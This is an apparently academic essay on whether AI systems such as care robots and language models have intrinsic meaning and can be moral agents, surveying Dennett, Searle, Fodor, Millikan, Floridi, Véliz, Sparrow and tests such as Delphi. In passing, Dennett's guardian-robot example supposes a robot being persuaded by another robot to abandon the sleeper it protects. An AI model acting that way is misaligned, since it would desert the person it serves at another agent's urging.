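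Few philosophers would object to any of this, but more would object when Dennett applies it to a person. He imagines moving a man called Jones to a planet whose "schmorses" look just like horses. Jones sees one and either mistakenly believes that it is a horse or correctly believes that it is a schmorse. Believers in original intentionality think there is a fact about which he believes, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett thinks there may be no such fact, just as with the vending machine. In *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, Dennett (1993) explained that he chose a device too simple for anyone to look for hidden facts about its meaning, and he challenged his opponents to say which feature of a person makes a different principle apply.

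### A robot that guards a sleeper

One proposed difference between people and machines is that people pursue goals by their own judgement, so Dennett describes a machine that does so too. In his thought experiment, you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. The capsule needs energy and protection for four centuries. A fixed installation couldn't move if someone decided to build a freeway through it, so you put the capsule inside a giant robot. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger, and compete or form alliances with other people's robots. Because you will be unconscious, it must make its own plans. It may start projects that last a century, and another robot might persuade it to abandon you.

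On the usual view, the robot's plans still have only derived meaning, because protecting you is the reason it exists. Dennett replies that people are in the same position. The biologist Richard Dawkins described organisms as survival machines for their genes, which can't act quickly or intelligently for themselves. People can ignore their genes' interests, as someone does who chooses not to have children, and the robot can ignore the sleeper's. The argument then runs as follows:

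1. The robot's states have only derived meaning, however clever it is, because its purposes come from its owner.
2. Human purposes come from natural selection in a similar way.
3. So human thoughts have only derived meaning too.

Selection does the designing, and genes only benefit from it. Selection has no foresight and represents nothing, yet it can favour a feature for one reason rather than another, as it favoured hearts because they pump blood. Dennett traces the meaning of a shopping list to the shopper, and the shopper's own meaning to selection, where the chain ends.

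Dennett also concludes that people have no special authority about what their own thoughts mean, and that where two interpretations fit equally well, no deeper fact decides between them. Suppose a tribe uses the word "glug" for an explosive marsh gas, and the only such gas they have encountered is methane. A visitor shows them acetylene, and they call it glug. Dennett thinks there is no fact about whether they are wrong, because nothing has settled whether "glug" means methane or any gas of that general kind.

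### What this does to the disputed claim

According to the argument against artificial moral agents, moral decisions require intrinsic meaning, which neither architecture creates. If Dennett is right, brains don't create it any more than these architectures do. If moral decisions do require it, then nurses don't make moral decisions either. Anyone who agrees with Dennett but thinks nurses do make moral decisions has to reject that requirement, as Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders do on other grounds.

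This doesn't make the care robot a moral agent. A vending machine and a nurse may both have derived meaning, but only the nurse can consider why a patient is refusing a medicine. For Dennett, the important differences are in how flexibly a system responds to reasons and how well it monitors itself. A symbolic program could in principle match a trained network on both.

However, the argument's third step relies on an ambiguity. A thermometer's reading has derived meaning because it depends on people who interpret it. Natural selection gave people their purposes, but it doesn't interpret their thoughts. Human meaning could therefore have come from selection and still be intrinsic, like the student's thought about uranium, which came from her teachers.

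The case against machines still fails once this is corrected. If people can have intrinsic meaning despite where their purposes came from, so might the survival robot, whose owner is asleep and isn't interpreting anything. The sceptic needs a difference between robots and people other than the fact that robots got their purposes from something else.

### The intentional stance

Dennett based his account of belief on prediction. To predict a chess computer's next move, you could study the voltages in its circuits (the physical stance) or rely on what its designers built it to do (the design stance). It is usually easier to assume that the computer wants to win and knows the position, and then look for the best move. Dennett called this the intentional stance. You treat a system as a rational agent and work out what it should do given the beliefs and desires it ought to have. In his view, a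 system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts is a believer in the full sense of the word.

Dennett denied that this made belief a pretence. In "True Believers" (1981), he imagined Martians who could use physics alone to predict a stockbroker's every movement, including each button pressed and each sound spoken. They would not see that countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. They would miss a pattern that exists whether or not anyone notices it. Keshet objects that successful prediction doesn't make a belief meaningful to the system, but this objection depends on meaning being something more than such patterns, which Dennett denies.

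Dennett also thought that real and "as-if" purpose differ only in degree. Engineers range from those who adopt whatever design occurs to them to those who see exactly why one design is better. No engineer responds perfectly to reasons, just as no bearing is free of friction, so Dennett saw no point on this scale at which real purpose begins.

Ruth Millikan, whose work on functions Dennett admired, argues in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* that he has the order of explanation backwards, because the design stance is more basic than the intentional stance. If the intentional stance only extends a pattern of sensible behaviour to the next case, it doesn't explain that behaviour. Similarly, if every boy in a room was born on a weekday, you can infer that Johnny, who is in the room, was too, but you haven't explained why. It isn't even clear why the pattern of sensible behaviour should continue.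 Ink marks that match the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm are a guide to the rest of the city only if someone drew them as a map. In the same way, a few sensible actions are good evidence of more to come only if selection, or something that selection produced, has made the creature sensible.

### Searle's reply

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle distinguished a thirsty person, who has a real desire, from an unwatered lawn, which only behaves as if it had one. He argued that without this distinction everything has a mind, since even a falling stone behaves as if it wanted to reach the centre of the earth. Dennett can answer that physics already predicts the stone's fall perfectly well, so treating the stone as an agent adds nothing. This answer separates people from stones, but it does not give Searle the distinction he wanted between real desires and convincing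 imitations.

Searle had a more precise argument, which Uriah Kriegel reconstructs. A person can want water without wanting H₂O, although they are the same substance, because thoughts present things under particular aspects. Searle argued that only the way things seem to the thinker settles which aspect a thought involves, and that no outside description of behaviour or neurons can. An unconscious state therefore has intrinsic meaning only if it could become conscious. This would give the sceptic the difference that origin couldn't supply. But it isn't obvious that feeling you mean one thing rather than another makes it so. The tribe could be sure what they mean by "glug" and still have nothing in mind that excludes acetylene.

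### Whether selection can favour one thing over another

Fodor's main objection is that meaning couldn't come from a process like natural selection. A frog that snaps at small black dots eats as well as one that snaps at flies, since most of the dots in its pond are flies. In *Against Darwinism*, Fodor accepts that selection keeps such frogs but asks what makes it selection *for* catching flies. He imagines a Granny who breeds zinnias to sell, where the ones that sell happen to have elaborate roots. She is selecting for price rather than for elaborate roots because price is what she has in mind, whereas natural selection has nothing in mind. Fodor (1996) likewise held in *Deconstructing Dennett's Darwin* that the intentionality of minds is quite different from that of selection.

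In *Granny versus mother nature*, Dennett answered that Darwin's idea explains how meaning can come gradually out of the meaningless. That states the hope without showing how the steps work. *On Fodor on Darwinian Evolution* replies more directly that "select for" refers only to whatever enhances reproductive success, so no mind is needed.

The philosopher Elliott Sober had already described a toy that shows how selection for a property can depend on causes and not on anyone's intentions. Balls of several sizes lie on a tray with holes, and only the smallest, which are all green, fall through when a child shakes it. The toy selects green balls, but it selects for smallness, because a small ball painted red would still fall through and a large green one would not. In the same way, eating black dots helps a frog survive only when the dots are edible, and a frog in a pond full of lead pellets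 would not survive by eating them.

The toy doesn't settle every version of Fodor's question. Flies are also frog food and packages of protein, and all of these descriptions help explain why snapping was useful. Millikan accepts that the frog's state is vague in this respect. She also accepts that selection can pull in two directions, as it does on a peacock's tail, which has to attract mates without making flight impossible. But she thinks these problems don't spread to everything else the animal represents. Losing the evidence about a selection history doesn't make the history itself indefinite, and she expects most human thoughts to have fairly definite contents.

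Dennett accepts the teleosemantic view that meaning depends on selected functions. Teleosemantics also draws a real distinction between states that have such functions and states that people merely interpret as having them, but Dennett thinks that attributing a function is itself a matter of interpretation, so the distinction can't be sharp. Millikan's teleosemantic position seems stronger for ordinary cases, since Sober's toy would select for smallness even if nobody looked at it.

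Dretske tried to limit original intentionality to systems that learn, which would favour trained networks. In correspondence that Dennett quotes, Dretske accepted that an artefact could acquire original intentionality, but not that it could have it at the moment of creation. Fodor objected that no clear moment marks when learning stops and mistakes become possible. Many neural networks do have something close to such a moment, because developers fix the weights before release. Dennett also objected that if learning can give a state meaning within a lifetime, selection can do the same for innate states over generations. This doesn't count against networks, but it weakens the contrast with written programs, because programmers who test many versions of a rule and keep the one that works are also selecting.

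### Schweizer's argument that content does no work

Paul Schweizer agrees with Searle that operating on symbols by shape can't produce meaning, but he rejects the assumption that minds have intrinsic meaning for a program to lack. Schweizer, in *Cognitive Computation sans Representation*, argues that what a symbol represents makes no difference to a computation. Consider a machine that takes two digits and puts out one:

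| Inputs | Output | Reading 1 as "true" | Reading 0 as "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | false, false: false | true, true: true |
| 0, 1 | 1 | false, true: true | true, false: false |
| 1, 0 | 1 | true, false: true | false, true: false |
| 1, 1 | 1 | true, true: true | false, false: false |

The machine computes "or" on one reading of its digits and "and" on the other. It performs the same steps either way, and would do so even if nobody interpreted the digits. The Brains Blog's *Does Computation Require Representation?* (2015) supports the general point that one can define almost any standard computing system without mentioning representations. Schweizer concludes that if the brain computes, meaning plays no part in its work either.

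In *Conceptual Inversion and the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Schweizer takes a more radical view than Dennett's. He argues that even complete knowledge of how a brain works would reveal nothing that is about anything. He accepts that brains contain maps and other structures that match the surroundings, and that it is convenient to call them representations, but he thinks only cause and effect are involved. He also argues that a robot able to do everything people do would plainly lack intrinsic meaning, so people must lack it too. This reverses the familiar argument that such a robot must have intrinsic meaning because people do. He thinks consciousness explains only why it seems to us that we have it.

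Training doesn't change his verdict on networks. Someone could copy a trained network's weights into a new system, which would behave identically without ever having learned anything. Teleosemantics has a plausible answer. A newborn's heart has never helped anyone survive, but it has a function because it descends from hearts that did. A copied network likewise descends from the one that developers trained.

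The general argument also proves less than Schweizer wants. Sunburn and a chemical burn might leave skin in exactly the same condition, so that it heals the same way, but it would still be a fact, not a convention, that the sun caused one of them. Similarly, a state's history may settle what the state is about even if its present structure doesn't reveal it. Schweizer replies that no such history amounts to real aboutness, which he thinks would require something like an arrow from the mind to its object. Few of his opponents believe in such an arrow, and they think a causal history that allows for mistakes is enough.

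### Morality "in concept"

In *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, Pock, Ye and Moore (2023) apply a similarly undemanding idea of meaning to morality. They define meaning as a relation in which one experience picks out another. For an animal, for example, a loud noise signifies a threat. A concept consists of many such relations, which an agent learns from its surroundings. The definition requires neither consciousness nor intention. In a language model, the text so far is the sign, the next token is its object, and training shapes the concepts.

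They regard values such as fairness as social objects, made up of everything people in a society associate with them. Much of this is in writing, so they conclude that a model trained on enough text has already grasped morality "in concept", including its contradictions. Preference fine-tuning then removes some of this variety and leaves the values of whoever did the tuning. They acknowledge that communities with mainly oral traditions are poorly represented from the start.

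Pock and colleagues also consider the objection that the model's meaning is only what we ascribe to it. They answer that the same is true of people, and that denying meaning to people on this ground leads to solipsism, the view that only one's own mind exists. But they overlook that something can really have a property we ascribe to it, as a patient can have the fever a doctor ascribes to them. A sceptic can therefore say that people have the meaning we ascribe to them and models don't, without doubting that other people have minds.

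Their account also has trouble explaining mistakes. Suppose a model outputs that there is nothing wrong with helping a friend spread fake news. They suggest that we might treat this as evidence of a moral outlook that exists in society, rather than immediately correcting it. That could be useful to someone studying values. But if every output counts as a record of some outlook, the model can never be wrong about morality, just as a state that means "horse or cow at night" can never be wrong about horses. They also grant that models don't prioritize one context over another. A care robot with such a model would have most of society's views about refusing medicine, but would still need a way to choose among them.

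### What would settle the matter

Dennett would have to show that selection leaves open the content of ordinary thoughts, not just of odd cases such as "glug". Millikan would have to show that selection does fix the content of thoughts much more complicated than a frog's, including thoughts about consent or fairness, which no ancestor survived by detecting in any simple way.

Searle would need to identify what consciousness contributes without relying on how meaning seems from the inside, and then explain why no robot could have it. Fodor offered an account that doesn't depend on functions. In his account, "horse" means horses even though cows sometimes cause people to say it, because cows have this effect only if horses do, while horses would have it even if cows never did. Dennett objected that this doesn't show that the word means only horses, rather than horses and anything that looks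 like one. Even if Fodor could answer him, his account doesn't mention biology, so a trained network's state might meet the condition just as well as a person's.

Schweizer thinks words in a public language get their meanings from communities and their surroundings, but he concedes that such theories presuppose mental and intentional notions. He would have to explain how a community whose thoughts are about nothing could give the word "harm" a meaning. Pock and colleagues would have to show that relations among tokens can make a model's concept of harm be about injured patients, and not only about the words people use for them.

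## Whether a moral decision requires intrinsic meaning

Suppose the sceptics are right and none of the care robot's states has meaning of its own. A confused patient refuses her insulin, the robot reports it, and a doctor arrives in time. The argument against artificial moral agents has a second premise, that moral decisions require intrinsic meaning, and it implies that the robot hasn't made a moral decision. How plausible this is depends on which of four things a moral decision involves:

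- producing a morally right outcome, as the robot did if the patient got the help she needed
- judging that reporting is right
- reporting for the right reason, which here is that the patient would otherwise come to harm
- being responsible, and so deserving credit for reporting or blame for staying silent

A person can judge correctly, act for a good reason, or be fully responsible for what they do without doing all three. A nurse who knows she ought to report a problem, but does it only to keep her job, judges correctly and acts for the wrong reason. A five-year-old who fetches a doctor because her grandmother is ill acts for a good reason, but we wouldn't fully blame her if she forgot.

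A system doesn't need intrinsic meaning to produce good outcomes. A smoke alarm, for example, saves lives although its beep has only derived meaning. The dispute is about whether judgement, reasons and responsibility require intrinsic meaning.

### Moral agents without minds

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders set the bar lowest. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), they count any agent that can cause moral good or evil as a moral agent. To be an agent at all, a thing needs three properties:

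- Interactivity: it and its surroundings can act on each other.
- Autonomy: it can change its state without a direct prompt from outside.
- Adaptability: its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

Whether a thing has these properties depends on what an observer takes into account. Floridi and Sanders call a chosen set of observable features a level of abstraction. One of their examples is Menace, a machine that Donald Michie built from about 300 matchboxes to play noughts and crosses. Each box stands for a position on the board and contains coloured beads for the possible moves. The operator draws a bead at random from the box for the current position and plays that move. If Menace loses, the operator removes the bead drawn from each box. If the game is tied, the operator adds one more bead of the same colour to each of those boxes, and if Menace wins, the operator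 adds three.

Suppose a box holds two red beads and two blue, so the chance of playing red is 0.5. If Menace plays red and wins, the box holds five red beads and two blue, and the chance rises to about 0.71. If it loses, one red bead and two blue remain, and the chance falls to about 0.33. After enough games, Menace never loses.

Menace's learning can't be seen in a single game, but it visibly adapts over a tournament, so at that level it counts as an agent. It doesn't count as one at the level of someone who looks inside the boxes and sees only a fixed rule for adding and removing beads.

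Floridi and Sanders then describe two hospital agents, H and W. Both monitor patients, make decisions and revise their procedures after successes and failures. H kills a patient and W cures her. One of them is human and the other is a machine, but an observer at this level can't tell which is which. Floridi and Sanders conclude that both are moral agents. They don't require a moral agent to have intentional states, partly because nobody can reliably observe such states from outside.

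In their terms, such an agent is accountable, which means only that it is the source of some good or harm. A search-and-rescue dog can be the source of a rescue even if the search is just a game to it. An agent is morally good if some measure of its conduct, such as the share of messages an email filter sorts wrongly, stays within a limit. People set the limit, and if a machine exceeds it, they can modify, disconnect or delete the machine without blaming it.

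Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, objects that identifying something as a moral agent already means treating it as responsible. This dispute is partly about what "moral agent" means. But Floridi and Sanders themselves say that responsibility requires the right intentional states. They have therefore shown only that a machine without meaning can be a moral agent in the sense of causing good or harm, which few sceptics would deny.

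### Acting for a reason

The philosopher Thomas Powers requires more of a moral agent, which he says must act for reasons of its own and thereby harm or benefit someone who matters morally. Following Donald Davidson, he takes a reason to be a favourable attitude towards some kind of action, together with a belief that the action in question is of that kind. For example, Smith embraces Jones because he wants to seem warm and believes that an embrace will have that effect.

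Suppose a computer kills Jones. Powers thinks we would be tempted to call the computer an agent if its representations of where Jones is standing and what to do to him caused the killing, but not if an electrical surge had switched the circuits. Since a programmer could have put those representations there, Powers also requires them to have "internal" intentionality, which is roughly intrinsic meaning. He therefore accepts the second premise of the argument against artificial moral agents but rejects the first, because he thinks future computers could have such states.

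His defence of that possibility is weak. He asks what evidence anyone could have that a computer's states are not meaningful to it, but one could ask the same about a thermostat. He also argues that states can have content without consciousness, because a book has content and is not conscious. By his own distinction, though, a book's content is external, because readers and writers supply it.

Powers is still right to connect reasons with meaning. Suppose a number in the care robot makes it report refusals. The hospital interprets the number as harm to the patient, while its insurer interprets it as the likely cost of a lawsuit. If interpretation alone determines what the number means, the robot reports refusals for the patient's sake according to the hospital and to save money according to the insurer. Nothing about the robot makes one interpretation more correct than the other, so it has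 no reason of its own.

Acting for the right reason therefore seems to require content that doesn't depend on who is interpreting it. That content might come from training, as teleosemantic theories allow, and the example doesn't show that it has to be conscious. Dennett would look at the robot's wider behaviour, such as whether it reports more often when a lawsuit is likely.

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser tried to explain why reasons matter even when the outcome is the same. According to *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), they thought existing objections to autonomous weapons relied too much on contingent shortcomings. They wanted an objection that would apply even to a weapon that made no mistakes.

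Purves and his colleagues imagine a racist who joins the army in a just war because the enemy soldiers belong to an ethnic group he hates. He obeys the laws of war and kills only legitimate targets, but something still seems wrong with sending him. They also imagine a sociopathic soldier who follows the same rules but doesn't regard harm to anyone as a reason against an action. They think an autonomous weapon would be like the sociopath.

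They don't treat this objection as decisive. A landmine that could tell soldiers from civilians would, unlike an ordinary one, choose whom to kill, and it would do so without having the right reasons. But they accept that it might still be better overall because it would spare civilians.

They also argue that no set of rules can capture morality, so a computer that applies rules can't make moral judgements. This is a more serious problem for the Andersons' robots than for a trained network, which doesn't apply explicit moral rules. The example of the two soldiers shows why we might care about an agent's reasons, but not that a machine can't have good ones. For that, Purves and his colleagues rely on the claim that machines lack the necessary attitudes, which the defenders of trained networks dispute.

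### Whether reasons have to be felt

Véliz thinks that an agent can't have moral reasons unless it can feel. Her moral zombie acts exactly as we do but experiences nothing. Someone asks it to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts, and it moves. Véliz doubts that it is responding to her reason, since it has never felt pain. In the same way, a robot that offers to carry someone's heavy shopping is following an instruction, because it has no idea what aching arms feel like. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

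1. Acting for a moral reason requires valuing something.
2. Valuing something requires the ability to feel.
3. Algorithms don't feel anything.
4. So algorithms can't act for moral reasons.

Kenneth Himma likewise held that deliberation and understanding require consciousness.

Véliz also expects machines without feelings to behave badly in unfamiliar cases, because programmers can give them only proxies for moral reasons. A robot instructed not to make people cry would refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer could add an exception for vaccines, but would then have to think of the next one. This is a fair criticism of written rules, but it fits language models less well, since they handle many exceptions that nobody listed. Language models also often change their answers when users give them reasons, so it is no longer true that an algorithm can only be programmed and never persuaded.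 Véliz could accept all this, since a moral zombie would do the same, but her case would then depend on the claim that valuing requires feeling.

Semler (2025) denies in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that a moral decision requires intrinsic meaning. Semler imagines philosophers helping to build a robot that can have any capacity except consciousness, and examines four capacities that a moral agent would need.

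To act intentionally, the robot needs beliefs, desires and intentions, but these don't have to feel like anything. For example, someone can want a marker so they can write on a whiteboard without having any feeling of wanting.

The robot also needs moral concepts and related ones such as pain. It wouldn't know what pain feels like, but it could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. Semler thinks this is enough to know one's obligations.

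Responding to moral reasons involves several steps. Someone whose quickest way home would injure a bystander has to notice this, count it as a reason against going that way, and take the longer route. Feelings help people with each step, but Semler argues that information and reasoning could take their place.

Semler borrows a list of the abilities involved in moral understanding from the philosopher Alison Hills, which includes explaining in one's own words why something is wrong and drawing the right conclusion in a similar case. Semler points out that people can understand why it is wrong to hurt an octopus even though they can't imagine what its suffering is like.

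Véliz would answer that people can extend their understanding to an octopus only because they have felt some pain themselves. Semler concedes that the people in these examples are conscious and that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness. The argument challenges Véliz to explain why knowing that pain is bad, and acting on that knowledge, isn't enough for having a moral reason, but it doesn't prove that a being without consciousness could have moral understanding.

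If Semler is right, a moral agent needs meaning but not consciousness. The imagined robot's beliefs about bystanders and its desire for other people to fare well are intentional states. Zacharus Gudmunsen similarly holds that a moral agent must have intentional states and respond to reasons but need not be conscious. In *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), Semler argues that existing AI systems can't act intentionally because they lack mental states.

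### A robot on the wrong planet

The philosopher David Leech Anderson, who isn't one of the Andersons behind the medicine robot, would deny that Semler's robot could have beliefs at all. In *Machine Intentionality, the Moral Status of Machines, and the Composition Problem* (2012), he describes a robot called Robby that behaves intelligently but isn't conscious. Robby's owner, John, has sent it to a distant planet to mine a medicinal compound, C1. Ordinary sensors don't work there, so Robby has special ones.

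When the market for C1 collapses, John moves Robby to another planet, where by luck the same sensors respond to C2, a valuable solvent. Robby now reports 4 kilograms of C1 about half a metre down when there are really 40 pounds of C2 at least 50 feet down. John fixes this with two cheap translation modules. One changes Robby's words before they reach its voice box, so everyone hears true statements about C2. The other changes incoming speech, so Robby's language system still receives statements about C1.

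It is now unclear whether Robby wants C1 or C2. If the modules are part of Robby, it seems to want C2. If they are separate devices, it still wants C1 and is mistaken about where it is. Anderson calls this the composition problem, and he thinks Robby's behaviour and causal connections can't solve it.

He then tells the same story about a neighbour, Sally. A kidnapper takes her to another planet and puts translation modules in her brain. Her senses there mislead her into believing she is at home growing flowers, when she is mining C2. It would be absurd to say that Sally now wants to mine C2, and if she discovers the truth, she can rightly complain that the kidnapper has wronged her.

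Anderson concludes that the difference lies in moral status. Sally's thoughts have definite content because she can be wronged and it matters to her what they are about. Nobody can wrong Robby, so its states mean whatever John finds it useful for them to mean. Anderson argues only that meaning requires moral status, but if acting for a reason requires meaning, his view implies that a robot nobody can wrong can't act for moral reasons. He allows that something other than consciousness might give a machine moral status, though he can't think what it would be.

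Sally's case is a good objection to theories on which present behaviour alone determines content. Teleosemantics can explain the case without mentioning moral status. Sally learned to recognise flowers on Earth, and her kidnapper's plans don't change what that learning selected. If Robby had learned to detect C1 through training of its own, John's new plans wouldn't change that either. Anderson objects that it would be arbitrary to say how long Robby would have to stay on the new planet before its words referred to C2. However, the boundary could be vague without John being the one who decides where it falls.

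### Answering for a decision

Responsibility may require much more than a state with the right content. Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, imagines a man, Adam, whose father is in a coma. If the doctors do everything they can, his father will probably live another decade in worse health; otherwise he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam consults an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, follows its advice and sleeps easily.

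Sparrow compares Adam with Brian, who uses an app to calculate his mortgage payments, and Charles, who lets a garage decide how to repair his car. Brian and Charles do nothing wrong, since anyone with the right expertise could solve their problems for them. But Adam's dilemma is his own, and if he later feels remorse, it will be for his decision, whatever the app advised.

Drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, Sparrow argues that moral advice gets part of its weight from the life of the person who gives it. A machine has no such life and can't vouch for what it says. It also couldn't face a dilemma of its own, because it makes no sense to suppose that guilt might ruin a machine's life or forgiveness transform it. We could attribute remorse to a machine only if we could tell real remorse from pretence, which Sparrow thinks would require the machine to have an expressive face and body.

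Adam's case shows that he can't hand his responsibility to an app, but not that the app's advice is wrong or that the app fails to make a judgement. An anonymous letter could contain wise advice even if Adam knew nothing about its author's life. Sparrow's point about remorse bears more directly on responsibility, but it isn't about intrinsic meaning. A robot could have states that were about harm in their own right and still have no life that guilt could ruin. Keshet also requires a responsible agent to have commitments, not just meaning.

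The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* takes the more practical view that useful military robots would need to interpret human blame and respond to it appropriately. If blame is meant to correct behaviour, blaming such a robot would make sense. Véliz says locking a robot in a cell would only stage a punishment, because the robot doesn't value freedom. These views are compatible if people can correct a robot without being able to punish it.

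Véliz also worries that blaming machines would let their designers and owners escape responsibility. This is a good reason to be careful about blaming machines, but it isn't evidence that they can't be moral agents. Semler's thesis separates agents whose actions can be morally wrong from agents who are also responsible for those actions. A robot that could act for reasons might therefore do wrong without deserving blame, and the people who deployed it could still be responsible.

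### Rules that come from someone else

Even if a robot had meaningful states, one might object that its moral rules weren't its own. Patrick Hew argued in 2014 that an artificial agent can deserve praise only if people outside it haven't supplied all its rules and all the mechanisms that produce them. He thought foreseeable technology couldn't meet this condition, so people would remain fully responsible for what their machines did.

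*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* uses levels of abstraction to make a similar point against Floridi and Sanders. A user sees only an agent's behaviour, but its designer can also see the table that controls it. If the agent can't modify that table, it isn't a moral agent and the designer is fully responsible for what it does.

Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, thinks that arguments of this kind often rely on an overly simple idea of programming. He is replying to the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker, who argued in 1981 that machines can't act. She thought that acting requires intentions, and that forming an intention requires thinking of oneself as "I", which no amount of programmed information could produce. Berkich says her argument treats a machine like a toy car whose route depends on the notches in a plastic disk. Real machines can gather information that no programmer gave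 them, learn by trial and error, evolve through mutation and selection, and write new programs, so they are more like a car that cuts its own notches when it meets an obstacle.

Berkich also thinks Baker made intentions too demanding even for people. If a caveman had to think "I shall climb this tree" before he climbed it, a sabre-toothed tiger might catch him first. On Davidson's account, he needs only a favourable attitude and a belief that together cause the action in the right way. The Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity received their destinations from mission control but mapped the terrain and chose their own routes. Berkich regards this as the crudest sort of intention, though he admits that showing a machine can have beliefs and attitudes would take a further argument.

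Children, like artificial agents, don't invent their moral rules. Parents teach a child not to lie, and the child didn't design the brain that learns the lesson. In 1950 Alan Turing suggested building a machine that resembled a child's mind and then educating it. Hew could reply that nobody designed the child's ability to learn. But if her parents had designed that ability, we still wouldn't excuse her for lying as an adult.

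A person who learned her morals from her parents is responsible because she can ask whether they were right and act on her answer. Training doesn't guarantee that a network can do this, even if its developers never wrote a moral rule. In principle, a program with written rules could do it if it could revise them for good reasons. Learning makes it harder to trace a robot's rules to a programmer, but that alone doesn't make them the robot's own.

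### What "wrong" would be about

AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* describes moral judgements as being about what is right or good in a "non-reductive sense", which suggests that a robot needs more than a state about harm to judge an act wrong. Harm can affect sensors, records and rewards, so it is clear how training could connect a state with it. It is less clear how training could connect a state with wrongness, and what such a state would be about depends on what moral language does.

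Moral realists think there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion. Some identify wrongness with a natural property, perhaps a complicated one involving harm and consent. Richard Boyd, for example, held that a moral term refers to the property that causally regulates how people use it. On this view, a network could acquire a state about wrongness much as it could acquire one about harm.

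Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons raised a problem for this view with their Moral Twin Earth thought experiment. In a version with robots, suppose two communities both use "wrong" to guide action and assign blame, but harm regulates the word in one community and violations of consent regulate it in the other. Each community trains a care robot. When a competent patient refuses a life-saving drug, one robot says it would be wrong to leave him untreated and the other says it wouldn't. The robots seem to disagree, but if each community's word refers to whatever regulates its use, both could be right about different properties, and so could the people who trained them.

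Other realists hold that wrongness isn't a natural property and doesn't cause anything. This is a problem for any theory on which thoughts are about their causes. Gilbert Harman gave the example of someone who sees a group of youths set fire to a cat and immediately judges that the act is wrong. To explain the judgement, we need to mention the burning cat and the observer's moral outlook, but apparently not a separate fact that the act is wrong. If wrongness has no effects, it can't have caused the observer's thought, so a simple causal theory implies that human thoughts about wrongness aren't about wrongness either.

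Teleosemantics has a similar problem. Evolution and training can favour a state because it tracks harm or other people's disapproval, which affect what happens next, but not because it tracks something that has no effect.

A sceptic therefore can't use a causal theory to deny that a robot's state is about wrongness while assuming that a nurse's is. The theory may not apply to moral terms, since people can think about prime numbers even though prime numbers don't seem to cause anything. The sceptic would then have to explain how people think about wrongness and why a machine couldn't do it in the same way. Nicholas Sturgeon rejected Harman's starting point and argued that moral facts help explain events, as when the injustice of slavery helps explain why people came to oppose it. If he was right, a causal theory might work for both people and machines.

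Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit proposed moral functionalism, a theory of what moral terms mean, not a theory of mind. On their view, "wrong" refers to whatever property best fits the word's role in the morality we would share after careful reflection. Some parts of that role connect descriptions with moral verdicts, as in the principle that torturing people for fun is wrong. Other parts connect moral terms with one another, or moral judgements with motivation. For example, people who judge an act wrong usually have some inclination to avoid it.

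A language model could learn many of the verbal connections from text, but whether it had the connection with motivation would depend on what it did. If a care robot called an act wrong but was just as likely to perform it, its state would lack an important part of the role. The robot would also need states that were really about people and pain. Otherwise its network of moral terms might fit some other subject, just as Ressler's moral classifier could equally have sorted pork. Moral functionalism explains how a machine that already had ordinary meaning could get moral meaning, but not how it could get ordinary meaning in the first place.

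Expressivists hold that calling something "wrong" mainly expresses an attitude rather than describing it. Someone who calls lying wrong expresses disapproval or, in Allan Gibbard's version, something like a plan for how to live. On this view, a robot needs to be able to have the attitude, but none of its states has to track a property of wrongness. If disapproval has to be felt, Véliz's objection becomes stronger, because feeling would be part of the judgement and not just a source of motivation.

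If a plan is enough, a robot without feelings might qualify. Stahl expected cognitivist theories to be the most favourable to computers, but this version of expressivism may suit them better. The robot would still need some states with meaning of their own, because disapproval is always about something. To disapprove of abandoning a patient, it must have a state about abandoning a patient. If that state had only derived meaning, what the robot disapproved of would depend on how someone else interpreted it.

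## What tests of networks that make moral judgements show

Researchers have tested neural networks on moral cases for about twenty years. No test measures meaning directly, but tests can show whether a network's judgements depend on morally relevant facts, such as whether a patient understands what she is refusing, or on irrelevant details, such as the order of the options. They can also show whether a network handles cases unlike those it was trained on, which should be hard for a network that only imitates moral talk.

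### From killing and letting die to Delphi

In 2006 the philosopher Marcello Guarini published work that used small neural networks to examine fellow philosopher Jonathan Dancy's suggestion that people could learn morality without principles. The networks classified cases of killing and letting die. Each case had an agent, an act, a victim, and a motive or a consequence, such as Jill killing Jack in self-defence. After learning from cases that Guarini had labelled acceptable or unacceptable, the networks classified most of a further set as he did, without being given a principle. Guarini's conclusion was mixed, because the networks couldn't give reasons for their verdicts or notice that two verdicts conflicted and change one. People can revise their verdicts in this way, and Guarini thought principles best explained how they do it.

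These networks had the same weakness as the care robot's single unit. Guarini chose both the vocabulary and the labels, so "Jack" and "kills" were input patterns that could have stood for anything.

Don Howard and Ioan Muntean proposed using a population of networks. An evolutionary algorithm would keep and vary the networks that handled moral data best, and the surviving agent would build up stable dispositions comparable to virtues. The proposal was mostly a design, but it includes a history of selection, which teleosemantic theories require for meaning. However, the algorithm would select networks for matching the verdicts in their data, so their states would have the function of tracking those verdicts, whether or not the verdicts were right.

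In 2021, Liwei Jiang and colleagues released Delphi, a much larger network that took ordinary sentences as input. They built it by training a language model on 1.7 million moral judgements by people. Delphi labelled killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save your child as okay, and killing a bear to please your child as wrong. People who checked its answers accepted about 92 percent of them.

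That figure measures agreement with common opinion. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, compare Delphi to a system that perfectly predicts how people answer mathematical questions. Many people believe that division always makes a number smaller, so the system would give that answer too, and we wouldn't credit it with understanding division. Delphi's answers about bears show some sensitivity to purpose, but someone who had read enough opinions about bears and children could give the same answers without caring or even knowing what a bear was.

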